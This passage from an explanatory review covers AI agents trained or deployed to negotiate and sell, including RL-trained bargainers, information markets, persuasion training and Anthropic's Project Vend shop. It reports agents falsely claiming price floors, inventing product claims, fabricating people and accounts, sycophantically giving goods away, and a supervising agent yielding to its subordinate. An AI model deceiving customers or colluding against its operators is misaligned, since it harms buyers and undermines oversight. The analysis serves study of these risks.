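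Liu and colleagues then changed the market so that there were five buyers, the seller had nine messages, budgets could be anywhere from 40 to 115 per cent of list price, and buyers chose their own opening bids. The trained seller earned 0.540 and GPT-5.1 earned 0.400. The gap narrowed partly because the opening bids now gave useful information. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid 64 per cent of the time. The share of the trained seller's sales that went to the richest buyer fell to 71 per cent, but it was still the highest of any model.

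In this market, GPT-5.1 made a sale in 95 per cent of negotiations and the trained seller in 71 per cent. The trained seller earned more from fewer sales, much like a shop that raises its posted price to maximise profit. Some of the sales it lost would have benefited both buyer and seller.

### Several products at once

In the September experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the seller three similar products and three buyers, each of whom would buy at most one. If the seller sold a cheap item to a rich buyer, it lost the chance to sell that buyer a more expensive one. The reward was the total profit divided by the profit from selling everything at list price. A dollar of profit therefore counted equally whichever item it came from, and the seller had good reason to concentrate on the expensive ones.

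For this experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted 6,500 Amazon products into 1,300 groups of five. They set the seller's cost for each product at the lowest price Amazon had ever sold it for, so the simulated profits are only a rough guide to what a real shop would earn.

In one example, the untrained seller had three video recorders to sell. It immediately accepted $45.66 for the cheapest, for a profit of $3.59. It then sold the middle one for $100 to a buyer who would have paid up to $252.12 for the most expensive. The last buyer valued the most expensive recorder at $149.76, but the seller asked for $150, and the buyer left without buying it. The seller's total profit was $47.60, which gave it a reward of 0.171.

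The trained seller sold the same three recorders for $140, $240 and $43.99, each to the buyer who made the best overall match. It made a profit of $225.93, for a reward of 0.813. It had some luck, since the buyer who had offered the untrained seller $45.66 opened at $40 this time, which was below cost, so the trained seller had to refuse.

The trained seller's average advantage was much smaller than in this example. It earned 0.407, compared with 0.379 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.309 for GPT-5.4. The untrained seller averaged −0.329, mainly because it broke the rules in 43 per cent of negotiations. In six altered markets, the trained seller's lead over the best general-purpose model grew from 0.028 to between 0.089 and 0.135. One of these markets sold only musical instruments, a more expensive category that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training.

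### False claims about the lowest price

The trained caddy seller said four times that it could not go below list price, then accepted $32.50. It compared the bids with its real cost throughout its private reasoning, so these statements were not slips. The trained cologne buyer claimed that it could go no higher than $30 when its budget allowed $26 more. Liu and colleagues treat this claim as part of the buyer's persuasive skill and call it "tactical finality". The caddy buyers, which came from the same training, also bluffed. The one with a budget of $25.83 called $10 its final offer.

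Untrained models also made false statements. The untrained caddy seller said its minimum was $20, then accepted $19. The cologne seller, also untrained, said it could not go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. The trained buyer's claim of a tight budget closely matches an example in its instructions. None of the three papers counts false statements before and after training, so it is unclear whether they became more common.

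None of the three rewards depends on honesty. The program calculates them from formal actions, so the same price earns the same reward whatever the agent has said. Training still favours false claims that increase profit, because GRPO makes every word of a successful negotiation more likely. Telling the truth can also reduce profit. When the untrained buyer honestly stated its $56 limit, it paid the full $56 and earned nothing. A buyer would have no incentive to make claims about its limit if the seller had learned to disregard them, but the opponents in these experiments never learned. The program has access to each agent's real limit, so it could subtract from the reward when an agent lies about it.

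The trained agents sometimes told the truth. When the recorder seller offered its last item at $50, it truthfully told the buyer that this was above its cost of $42.07. The buyer offered $43.99 and truthfully said this was the most it could pay, so the disclosure cost the seller nothing. The same disclosure to a richer buyer would have cost the seller money, because the buyer would have learned exactly how low the seller could go.

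### Does training for agreeableness make models bargain badly?

In the July paper, Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose models bargain badly because of how companies train them. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Liu and colleagues argue that people tend to reward politeness and cooperation, so the resulting models tend to close a deal rather than hold out for a good one. They recommend training on profit instead. Asking for profit in the instructions was not enough, since the general-purpose sellers in the July tests were given the reward formula and still bargained badly.

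Some of the results fit this explanation. In the September comparison, GPT-5.4 sold the most items, 78 per cent, but captured only 32 per cent of the possible profit. The trained seller sold 65 per cent and captured 43 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly found that their better-informed agents conceded too much, and Anthropic's office shopkeeper was also too generous.

Other results fit this explanation less well. An agreeable seller should close plenty of deals, but the untrained caddy seller reached a deal in only 36 per cent of negotiations and named a price below its cost in 15 per cent, which looks more like carelessness than agreeableness. Letting Kimi K2.6 reason before it answered raised its July reward from −0.101 to 0.077, so some of its weakness came from answering without reasoning. In the April paper, Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' low scores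 against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 earned 0.380 against that seller and 0.402 against the ordinary one, so the begging made little difference to its score.

None of the papers directly tests this by comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback. In September, Liu and colleagues more cautiously described the mismatch in training goals as "one possible contributor". Agreeableness can also benefit the customer. The customer who bought the caddy for $19 had been willing to pay up to $25.40, and a seller trained on profit would have tried to get the difference.

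### Customers who are all language models

The biggest limitation of these experiments is that every customer was a language model, and nearly all were versions of the same model. The April buyer practised against an untrained copy of Qwen3-30B, and the July and September sellers practised against copies of that buyer. Even the more varied buyers in the later tests were copies saved after 50, 60 and 70 rounds of the same training run. The only opponent from a different model family was GPT-5.4, when it played the seller in April. Lewis and colleagues, like Green and Plunkett, at least built their simulations from records of people bargaining, whereas Liu and colleagues used real Amazon prices but no human negotiations.

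Tactics that work on a model can fail on people. The caddy seller succeeded with a model buyer by repeating one price four times, but the agents of Lewis and colleagues lost many deals with people through the same kind of stubbornness.

Each simulated buyer also had a fixed budget, only one seller and at most a handful of messages, and remembered nothing afterwards. A person who hears the list price three times can buy the caddy elsewhere, complain about the shop or never come back. None of this could affect the seller's reward, so training gave the seller no incentive to protect its reputation.

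The simulation may be more realistic for shoppers who haggle through AI assistants, since the seller is then bargaining with a language model. But the assistants may run on different models from the ones the seller practised against, and the April buyer's reward fell by nearly half when it faced GPT-5.4. Assistants and sellers could also adapt to each other. Liu and colleagues suggest training both sides together to find out whether they settle into stable strategies or whether "cycles of predatory anchoring dominate the dialogue". They also recommend their method for marketplaces such as eBay and Craigslist, contracts between firms and job offer negotiations, where the other party would often be a person.

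## Using customers' payments as the training signal

Liu and colleagues' agents learned to get a better price for a product that somebody else had chosen. An agent could also learn from customers' payments what to supply. Reinforcement learning could use the payments as a reward that reflects the quality of the agent's work, but only if people pay for answers that help them and refuse to pay for useless ones.

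### Programs whose parts pay each other

Researchers have trained programs with payments since the 1980s, but at first the payers were mostly parts of the program itself. The computer scientist John Holland built a learner out of many simple rules, each with a condition and an action. According to Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber's *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rules whose conditions matched the situation bid for the right to act. The winners paid their bids to the rules that had just set up the opportunity, and an outside critic paid whichever rules were active when the program did something useful. Holland called this a bucket brigade because money passes back along the line of rules.

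Suppose three rules together solve a puzzle worth $10. The first pays $2 to make the opening move, the second pays the first $5 to take over, and the third pays the second $8 and collects the $10. They make $3, $3 and $2, so even a rule that acted long before the reward gets a share. If a rule's move doesn't help solve the puzzle, no other rule pays to take over from it, and it loses its bid. It eventually goes bankrupt, and the system replaces it.

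Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that many of Holland's rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could also profit by being active at the right moment even if its action did harm. The Hayek machine, which Baum named after the economist Friedrich Hayek in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), prevents this by letting only one small program at a time own the right to act. That program buys the right at auction from the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward and sells the right to the next owner. Payments between programs never create money, so if the programs make only profitable trades, a newcomer can get rich only by increasing what the outside world pays in.

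Baum and Durdanovic's version learned to copy stacks of up to 200 coloured blocks, while competing methods failed on stacks of more than eight. When they let extra money enter the system, it learned to exploit any way of "creating money" and stopped solving the problem. Kwee and colleagues found a later version hard to reproduce, and their own implementation typically got stuck at stacks of five.

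Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) revived the idea with language models in *Economy of Minds*. Their agents are different prompts for one frozen model, and they bid, pay each other and go bankrupt as in the Hayek machine. Agents built on a small Llama model solved 57 per cent of a set of mathematics problems in the best run and 44 per cent in the average run. The same model working alone solved 52 per cent.

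In all of these systems, the researchers decide what counts as success, and the internal payments only divide up the reward. An outside customer decides what is worth paying for, but can be mistaken or misled. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) suggests that "consumers" who bid for the outcomes they want could replace the fixed reward.

### Why information is hard to sell

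Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a researcher at the University of Warwick, has proposed a training method he calls reinforcement learning from market feedback, in which an AI sells information to people who have a decision to make and its earnings are its reward.

Information is hard to sell because customers can't judge its quality before reading it, and once they have read it, they no longer need to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. It would also spoil the training signal, because customers who pay first reward an attractive title, and those who read first may pay nothing even for excellent advice.

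*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending an AI to inspect information for sale and either buy it or forget it. An AI can do this because a program can delete what a language model has just read, whereas people cannot forget on purpose.

Rahaman and colleagues built a simulated market of this kind, the "information bazaar", and stocked it with passages from 725 research papers. A buying agent posts a question and a budget. Selling agents search their collections and send whole passages with prices. Software narrows these down to three, and a language model reads them and decides which to buy. The sellers of the purchased passages receive credits, and the system erases the rest from the buying agent's memory. The buying agent can then ask follow-up questions, and it writes its answer using only what it has bought.

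Inspecting passages before buying them improved GPT-4's choices. A language model had written each question from one passage, which therefore contained the answer. GPT-4 bought only that passage about 17 per cent more often when it could read the passages than when it saw only their titles. Rahaman and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge answers from an agent built on Llama 2. The answers kept improving as the agent spent more if it could inspect the passages, but stopped improving after about 50 credits if it could not.

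### How a purchase becomes a reward

Suppose a shopper is about to buy a washing machine for $400, and a similar model costs $430. The AI in training has learned that the pump in the cheaper machine usually fails and costs $120 to replace. It receives the shopper's goal and offers to sell them, for $20, a warning about the pump.

The shopper's buying agent reads the warning and concludes that the shopper should switch to the machine that costs $30 more but avoids a $120 repair. The warning is therefore worth $90, or $70 after its $20 price, so the agent buys it. The shopper then sees the warning, and the AI receives $20. In Pallavi Sudhir's sketch, a seller also pays for the buying agent's attention, whether or not it makes a sale. If that costs $1, the AI's reward is $19. If the AI had instead offered the news that the machine also comes in grey, the agent would have declined and forgotten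 it, and the reward would have been −$1.

Training could then compare several offers to the same shopper, much as Liu and colleagues compared several negotiations over the same product. Rahaman and colleagues did not train their sellers, which only searched for relevant passages. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have since built a working server for such a market but have not reported training a model on its payments.

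An AI trained this way would also learn the buying agent's weaknesses. In Rahaman and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 favoured whichever passage came last. When two passages contained the same information at different prices, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 sometimes bought the more expensive one. A seller rewarded with payments would learn to charge such buyers more. Newer models may not share these habits, but training would teach the seller to exploit any consistent quirk that affects what the buyer pays.

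### Payments instead of ratings

A person who rates an AI's answers may prefer one that merely sounds right. Pallavi Sudhir argues that payments give the judge better incentives. A buyer has a decision to make and money to lose, which is a reason to look past an answer's style. The buying agent can also shop for more information before it pays, such as a fact-check of the pump warning, so other sellers have a reason to expose a false claim.

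Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) show in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* that a single inspection does not achieve this. The buying agent can read everything the seller wrote but doesn't know what the seller left out. Their example uses an unnamed event, which could be the failure of the pump. The buyer puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent. The seller knows that many owners have complained, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 40 per cent, and that most of the complaints concern an old batch, which would bring it back down to 20 per cent. The information about the complaints looks more valuable to the buyer without the news about the batch, so the seller earns more by leaving that news out.

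Their remedy is to calculate the reward later. Copies of the AI contribute information in turn until none has anything worthwhile to add. The reward for contribution n is then

R = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | everything said] − p

where aₙ is the decision the buyer would have made after that contribution, U is how well the decision turns out, p is the price of the contribution, and E means the average expected by someone who has heard everything.

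Suppose the buyer's decision is a forecast, scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. Ignoring prices, mentioning only the complaints earns 0.31 if the buyer pays at once, while telling the whole truth earns 0.04. If another copy then mentions the old batch, the buyer can see that 40 per cent was a worse forecast than the original 10 per cent, so the reward for mentioning only the complaints falls to −0.05 and the other copy earns 0.09 for the correction.

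Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the method can still fail when the truth is expensive to defend. In one of their examples, a cheap but misleading reply makes a true statement look wrong, and answering that reply costs far more than the statement is worth. The AI then earns more by not telling the truth. The calculation also relies on the buyer's final beliefs, so a falsehood that no seller corrects still earns a reward.

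### Training on simulated shoppers' choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For the sales task, El and Zou used descriptions of 1,024 Amazon electronics products for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to write one paragraph that encouraged customers to buy the product "while staying true to the provided description".

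GPT-4o mini played the 20 customers, each a character with a short biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They read two pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose which product to buy. They saw no prices, spent no money and could not leave without buying, so "sales" means the share of choices that a pitch won.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote two pitches for a product, then learned to imitate the one most customers chose, along with the private reasoning that had led to it. This method discarded the losing pitch. Text feedback trained the model on the winning pitch in the same way, but also trained it to predict what each customer had written about both pitches. This gave the model some information about why a pitch had won, such as which details had appealed to people.

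El and Zou measured misrepresentation by having GPT-4o check each pitch against the product description. They repeated the experiment with customers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town.

| Customers | Model and training method | Gain in sales | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
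| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 4.0 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | 7.8 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 8.8 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | 7.1 | 2.4% | 3.6% |

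*The gain in sales is the trained model's share of choices against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50.*

The gain in sales seems to carry over to people. El and Zou showed paid participants pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), almost exactly the share it had won in simulation, but they didn't buy anything. Each participant also gave about 25 answers, which El and Zou treated as independent in their significance test, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

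### How much more the trained models misled

In their summary, El and Zou report a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, both applied to Llama with the biographical customers. The 14 per cent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

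Even that small rise is uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The whole difference came from the other check, in which it happened to flag fewer of the untrained model's pitches. The clearest increase was for Llama with text feedback and the demographic customers, where the rate rose in all three checks, by an average of about 11 pitches per thousand.

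El and Zou also used a strange question for this purpose. They asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice. A pitch can contradict the product description without recommending such conduct. Still, GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 18 of 20 pitches that El and Zou checked.

One of their examples of a misleading pitch was for a watch case. The untrained model did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model promised "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it promised soft and flexible silicone, which the description did not mention.

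Flagged pitches became more common, at least slightly, in nearly every version of the sales experiment, despite the instruction to stay true to the description. But El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself rather than from the customers' preferences. Their results suggest that training on sales does nothing to discourage false statements and probably encourages a few more.

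### What buyers can check

A payment rewards the seller for what the buyer believes when they buy. El and Zou's customers never saw the original description or received the watch case, so the claim that it was silicone was as persuasive as it would have been if it were true. A buying agent in the information bazaar can read a warning about a pump and judge whether it is relevant, but not whether it is true, so an invented warning would also earn $20 unless the agent found someone to contradict it.

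In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much unchecked claims hurt buyers. For each of ten real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon, an AI agent acted as the seller and wrote the description. The sellers received no training and were told only to get their tool selected more often. The buyers, the AI agents Claude Code and Codex, chose a tool for each question using the descriptions alone. The researchers had run all the tools beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

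Tang and colleagues used five models as sellers, and with all five, the descriptions came to overstate what the tools could do. With four of the models, buyers still chose capable tools. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average description ended up containing 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, and the descriptions became so alike that buyers often picked whichever tool was listed first. The share of questions these buyers could answer fell from 89 per cent to about 30 per cent, close to the result of choosing at random. Buyers had no memory of earlier questions, so failing one buyer did not make a tool less likely to be chosen by the next.

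Being able to check a seller's claims protects buyers only if they do it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a simulated customer who wants a refund and can look up the shop's policy. The researchers vary how much this customer trusts the shop's agent, which changes how readily the customer checks the policy but not the information available. A seller can gain more from a false claim when buyers trust it more.

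### Refunds and delayed payment

If the reward includes refunds, a false claim can cost the seller money. Suppose an honest pitch for the watch case sells to 50 of 100 shoppers at a profit of $10 each, and a pitch that falsely promises silicone sells to 56. Before returns, the false pitch earns $560 and the honest one $500. Each return costs the shop the $10 profit plus $5 for handling. If four buyers return the falsely described case, the two pitches earn the same, and if five or more do, the honest one earns more.

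A few returns are therefore enough, but only if buyers notice the problem and think a refund is worth the trouble. They may not notice, since many people can't tell silicone from other soft plastics. Refunds work even less well for information, because readers keep what they learned after getting their money back, which brings back the inspection paradox. If the agent handles its own refunds, it can also increase its reward by refusing them, as some models did in Vending-Bench, a simulated business.

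Withholding payment until the buyer has used the product gives the buyer more time to find faults, but it slows training. Liu and colleagues trained their April buyer over 60 rounds. If each round had taken two years, long enough to see whether a pump failed, the training would have lasted 120 years. A one-month delay would be practical, but it would favour products that last just over a month. Buyers could also falsely claim to be disappointed to avoid paying, so somebody would have to hold the money and settle disputes.

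Buyers can never check some claims. If the AI warns a shopper that the pump in one washing machine will fail, and the shopper buys a different machine for $430, they won't find out whether the warning was true. Their experience is the same either way, so neither refunds nor delayed payment would train the AI to be truthful.

### Payment by result

A seller can also be paid for what its product achieves. The Meaning Alignment Institute (MAI) proposes that people buy through an AI intermediary, which checks how well things turned out for them and pays sellers accordingly. The buyers define what counts as a good outcome. Similar contracts already exist in a few industries. Some airlines pay for maintenance based on whether their aircraft can fly on schedule, some health insurers pay for patients' health rather than for treatments, and cloud computing contracts tie payment to how much of the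 time the service works.

These contracts work best when both sides can agree on what happened. It is easier to agree on whether an aircraft left on time than on whether a month of advice made someone's life better. The result also depends on things the seller doesn't control. A clinic paid for healthy patients can do well by treating people effectively or by avoiding those who are already ill, and an AI adviser could learn to prefer customers whose problems were about to go away on their own. If the intermediary relies on customers' reports, sellers gain by persuading customers that things went well, and even a measured result is only a proxy for what the customer wanted.

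*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes rewarding a sales agent only for qualified sales and penalizing it for misrepresenting what it had done or could do. A sale would qualify only if the product fit the customer's needs and the agent's claims had enough support. However, someone would still have to judge fit and support, and payments were supposed to remove the need for judges.

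Programs can do some of this judging. Tang and colleagues measured unsupported claims by having a language model list what each description promised, then comparing the list with a record of what the tool had returned. A training procedure could use the same check to lower the reward when an agent makes unsupported claims. It would catch the invented silicone, because the product description is on file, but it would have no record to check "high-quality materials" against.

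## Claude as shopkeeper and as broker in Anthropic's offices

In 2025, Anthropic put its general-purpose model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. In this experiment, called Project Vend, customers paid real money and Anthropic tracked the shop's net worth as a score, but nobody used the payments to train Claude. Later that year, in Project Deal, staff in the same office let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them.

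### The first shop

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices for about a month under the nickname Claudius, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The company built the shop with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. It was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was "to generate profits from it", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

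Claudius chose the stock, set prices at the checkout and decided when to reorder. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. It talked to its customers, the office staff, on the messaging service Slack. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and hiring people to restock the shelves. The tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler.

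One of Andon Labs' founders told the podcast Latent Space that the company had expected the agent to study which snacks sold well and buy more of them. Anthropic's staff were more interested in ordering odd things over Slack. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and others wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid. The purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's worth.

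Staff also talked Claudius into giving out discount codes. It let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. At that discount, an item that cost the shop $8 and was listed at $10 would sell to nearly everyone for $7.50, a loss of 50 cents. Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

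Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer pointed out that the neighboring staff fridge had the same drink for free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

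Anthropic's staff were unusual customers, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. When the programmer Simon Willison read about the set-up, he first wondered whether they could be trusted not to trick Claudius, and in *Project Vend* he answered, "Evidently not!" Claudius refused their orders for sensitive items and their requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it rarely turned customers down over prices.

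### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the family in The Simpsons.

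The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security told it that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After that it went back to running the shop.

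Anthropic does not know what caused this. Some of the set-up was misleading, since messages that Claudius took for email were on Slack. Claudius's promise to deliver in person was false, like the caddy seller's claims about its lowest price, but it earned the shop nothing.

### New tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic then rebuilt the shop around newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It still did not train a model for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. In December it published a second account, also called *Project Vend* (2025), which describes the changes.

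Claudius got software for keeping track of customers and orders, a better web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before placing an order. When a customer asked for a new product, Anthropic now required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic writes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", and counts this procedure among the changes that helped most.

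A second agent, Clothius, took over custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to add logos in-house.

The third agent was a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius "wasn't really prioritizing financials", so the team gave it a boss instructed to be extremely capitalistic. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, ruled out any price with a margin under 50 per cent, and required Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions. Cash listed revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the amount still needed as $12,287.25, which is $63.55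 too low.

The shop's results improved during this phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. However, Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same months, and many customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

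### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Those were two of the problems Anthropic had hoped a chief executive would fix. But the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

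A refund costs the shop the full price of an item, while a discount usually costs it only part. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $4 each and 20 refunds of $20 each in one month, losing $800 in revenue. If discounts then fall by 80 per cent and refunds triple, the shop loses $80 to discounts and $1,200 to refunds. A manager who looked only at discounts would think the problem was nearly solved, although the total loss had risen to $1,280.

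Anthropic did not publish the sums involved, so the real losses may have fallen overall. It concluded that the business may have started making money "in spite of the CEO". Cash's rules also help to explain why the generosity moved from discounts to refunds. Its minimum margin applied to prices, so the shop could sell an item at a high price and then refund all of it without breaking the rule. The number of discounts stopped being a good proxy for money given away when customers could get the same favour in another form.

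Cash was also a poor supervisor because it ran on the same model as Claudius. One of the founders told Latent Space that Cash would start out strict, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would agree to an exception. When left alone overnight, the two sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Stronger prompting eventually reduced both the rambling and the unwise discounts.

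### Onions, shoplifters and a disputed election

Some of the remaining mistakes were deals that any careful business would have refused. An engineer asked to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of the $0.50 to $0.80 range it had found. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen.

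At $0.80 a pound the shop would owe $60, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. The shop was taking on the engineer's risk without charging for it. The contract was also illegal, because the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Neither agent noticed, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

When an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius offered them a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum. Other staff tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below market price.

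Claudius had also held a vote on what to call the chief executive. One person persuaded it, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir" after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir himself was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to Cash.

### The shop in a newsroom

As the novelty wore off at Anthropic, the company offered a vending machine to the Wall Street Journal. The three-week trial began in mid-November 2025, and the paper's Joanna Stern described it in an article republished by the Greek news site To Vima. She stocked the machine, and colleagues bargained with Claudius over Slack. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

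The newsroom first got the phase-one version, running on Sonnet 3.7. With only a few people in the channel, it followed its rules strictly. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day when everything was free. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, then gave them away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red, though Stern later returned the PlayStation.

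After a week, Anthropic switched to the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to lower prices or take special orders. Long then produced a fake document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the paper's staff. She added fake minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Cash discussed the documents with Claudius and accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

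The journalists were trying to break the shop, and the trial shows that the improvements in phase two gave little protection against people who kept trying. It doesn't show how much money the shop would lose to ordinary customers. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers its users. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as conversation filled its context window, the text it can take into account at once.

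### Was the shopkeeper too helpful?

Anthropic has offered two explanations for the losses. One is that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what customers asked. In December, Anthropic wrote that the models had made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The other explanation, which Anthropic stressed more after phase one, is that Claudius lacked suitable tools and a reliable memory.

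Missing tools explain the bad prices better than a wish to please does. An agent can sell a tungsten cube at a loss because it doesn't know what the cube costs, and Claudius priced goods much better once it could see its costs and had to do research before quoting. The Irn-Bru offer is hard to blame on helpfulness, because an agreeable assistant would have ordered the drink, which would have benefited both the shop and the customer. Bringing back the discount codes after agreeing to drop them looks like forgetfulness.

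Agents gave discounts even when their instructions told them not to, and better tools don't explain this. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes it as a common mistake at its seven vending machines, which stood in the offices of several AI and related companies. The machines had run on six language models, served more than 500 people and taken in more than $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. Andon Labs calls all the agents "very sycophantic", meaning that they flatter and go along with whoever they are talking to.

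In one of its examples, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked to spend $1,000 on these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been reasonable. The customer told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. The agent wrote out the numbers at each step while praising the customer's business sense.

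The agents' false statements also suggest a tendency to please customers. In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found, an agent invented something a customer had asked for. An agent running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b told a customer that a team of specialists reviewed its prices and, when asked, made up names for four of them. These agents lied to keep customers satisfied, sometimes at the shop's expense, while the caddy seller lied to get more money out of its buyers.

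Andon Labs found that reminding an agent about profit helped keep it on track. This fits the helpfulness and memory explanations equally well. The reminder gives the agent a second person to please, but it would also help an agent that had forgotten its goal after hundreds of messages.

Poor bargaining skill could produce the same softness. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models bargained in simulation over deals with several terms. They accurately worked out what the other side wanted and often conceded it, but did not consistently get something valuable in return. Sellers were more accommodating than buyers. When the researchers made agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A required procedure improved Claudius's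 prices, but this result suggests that procedures may help its haggling less.

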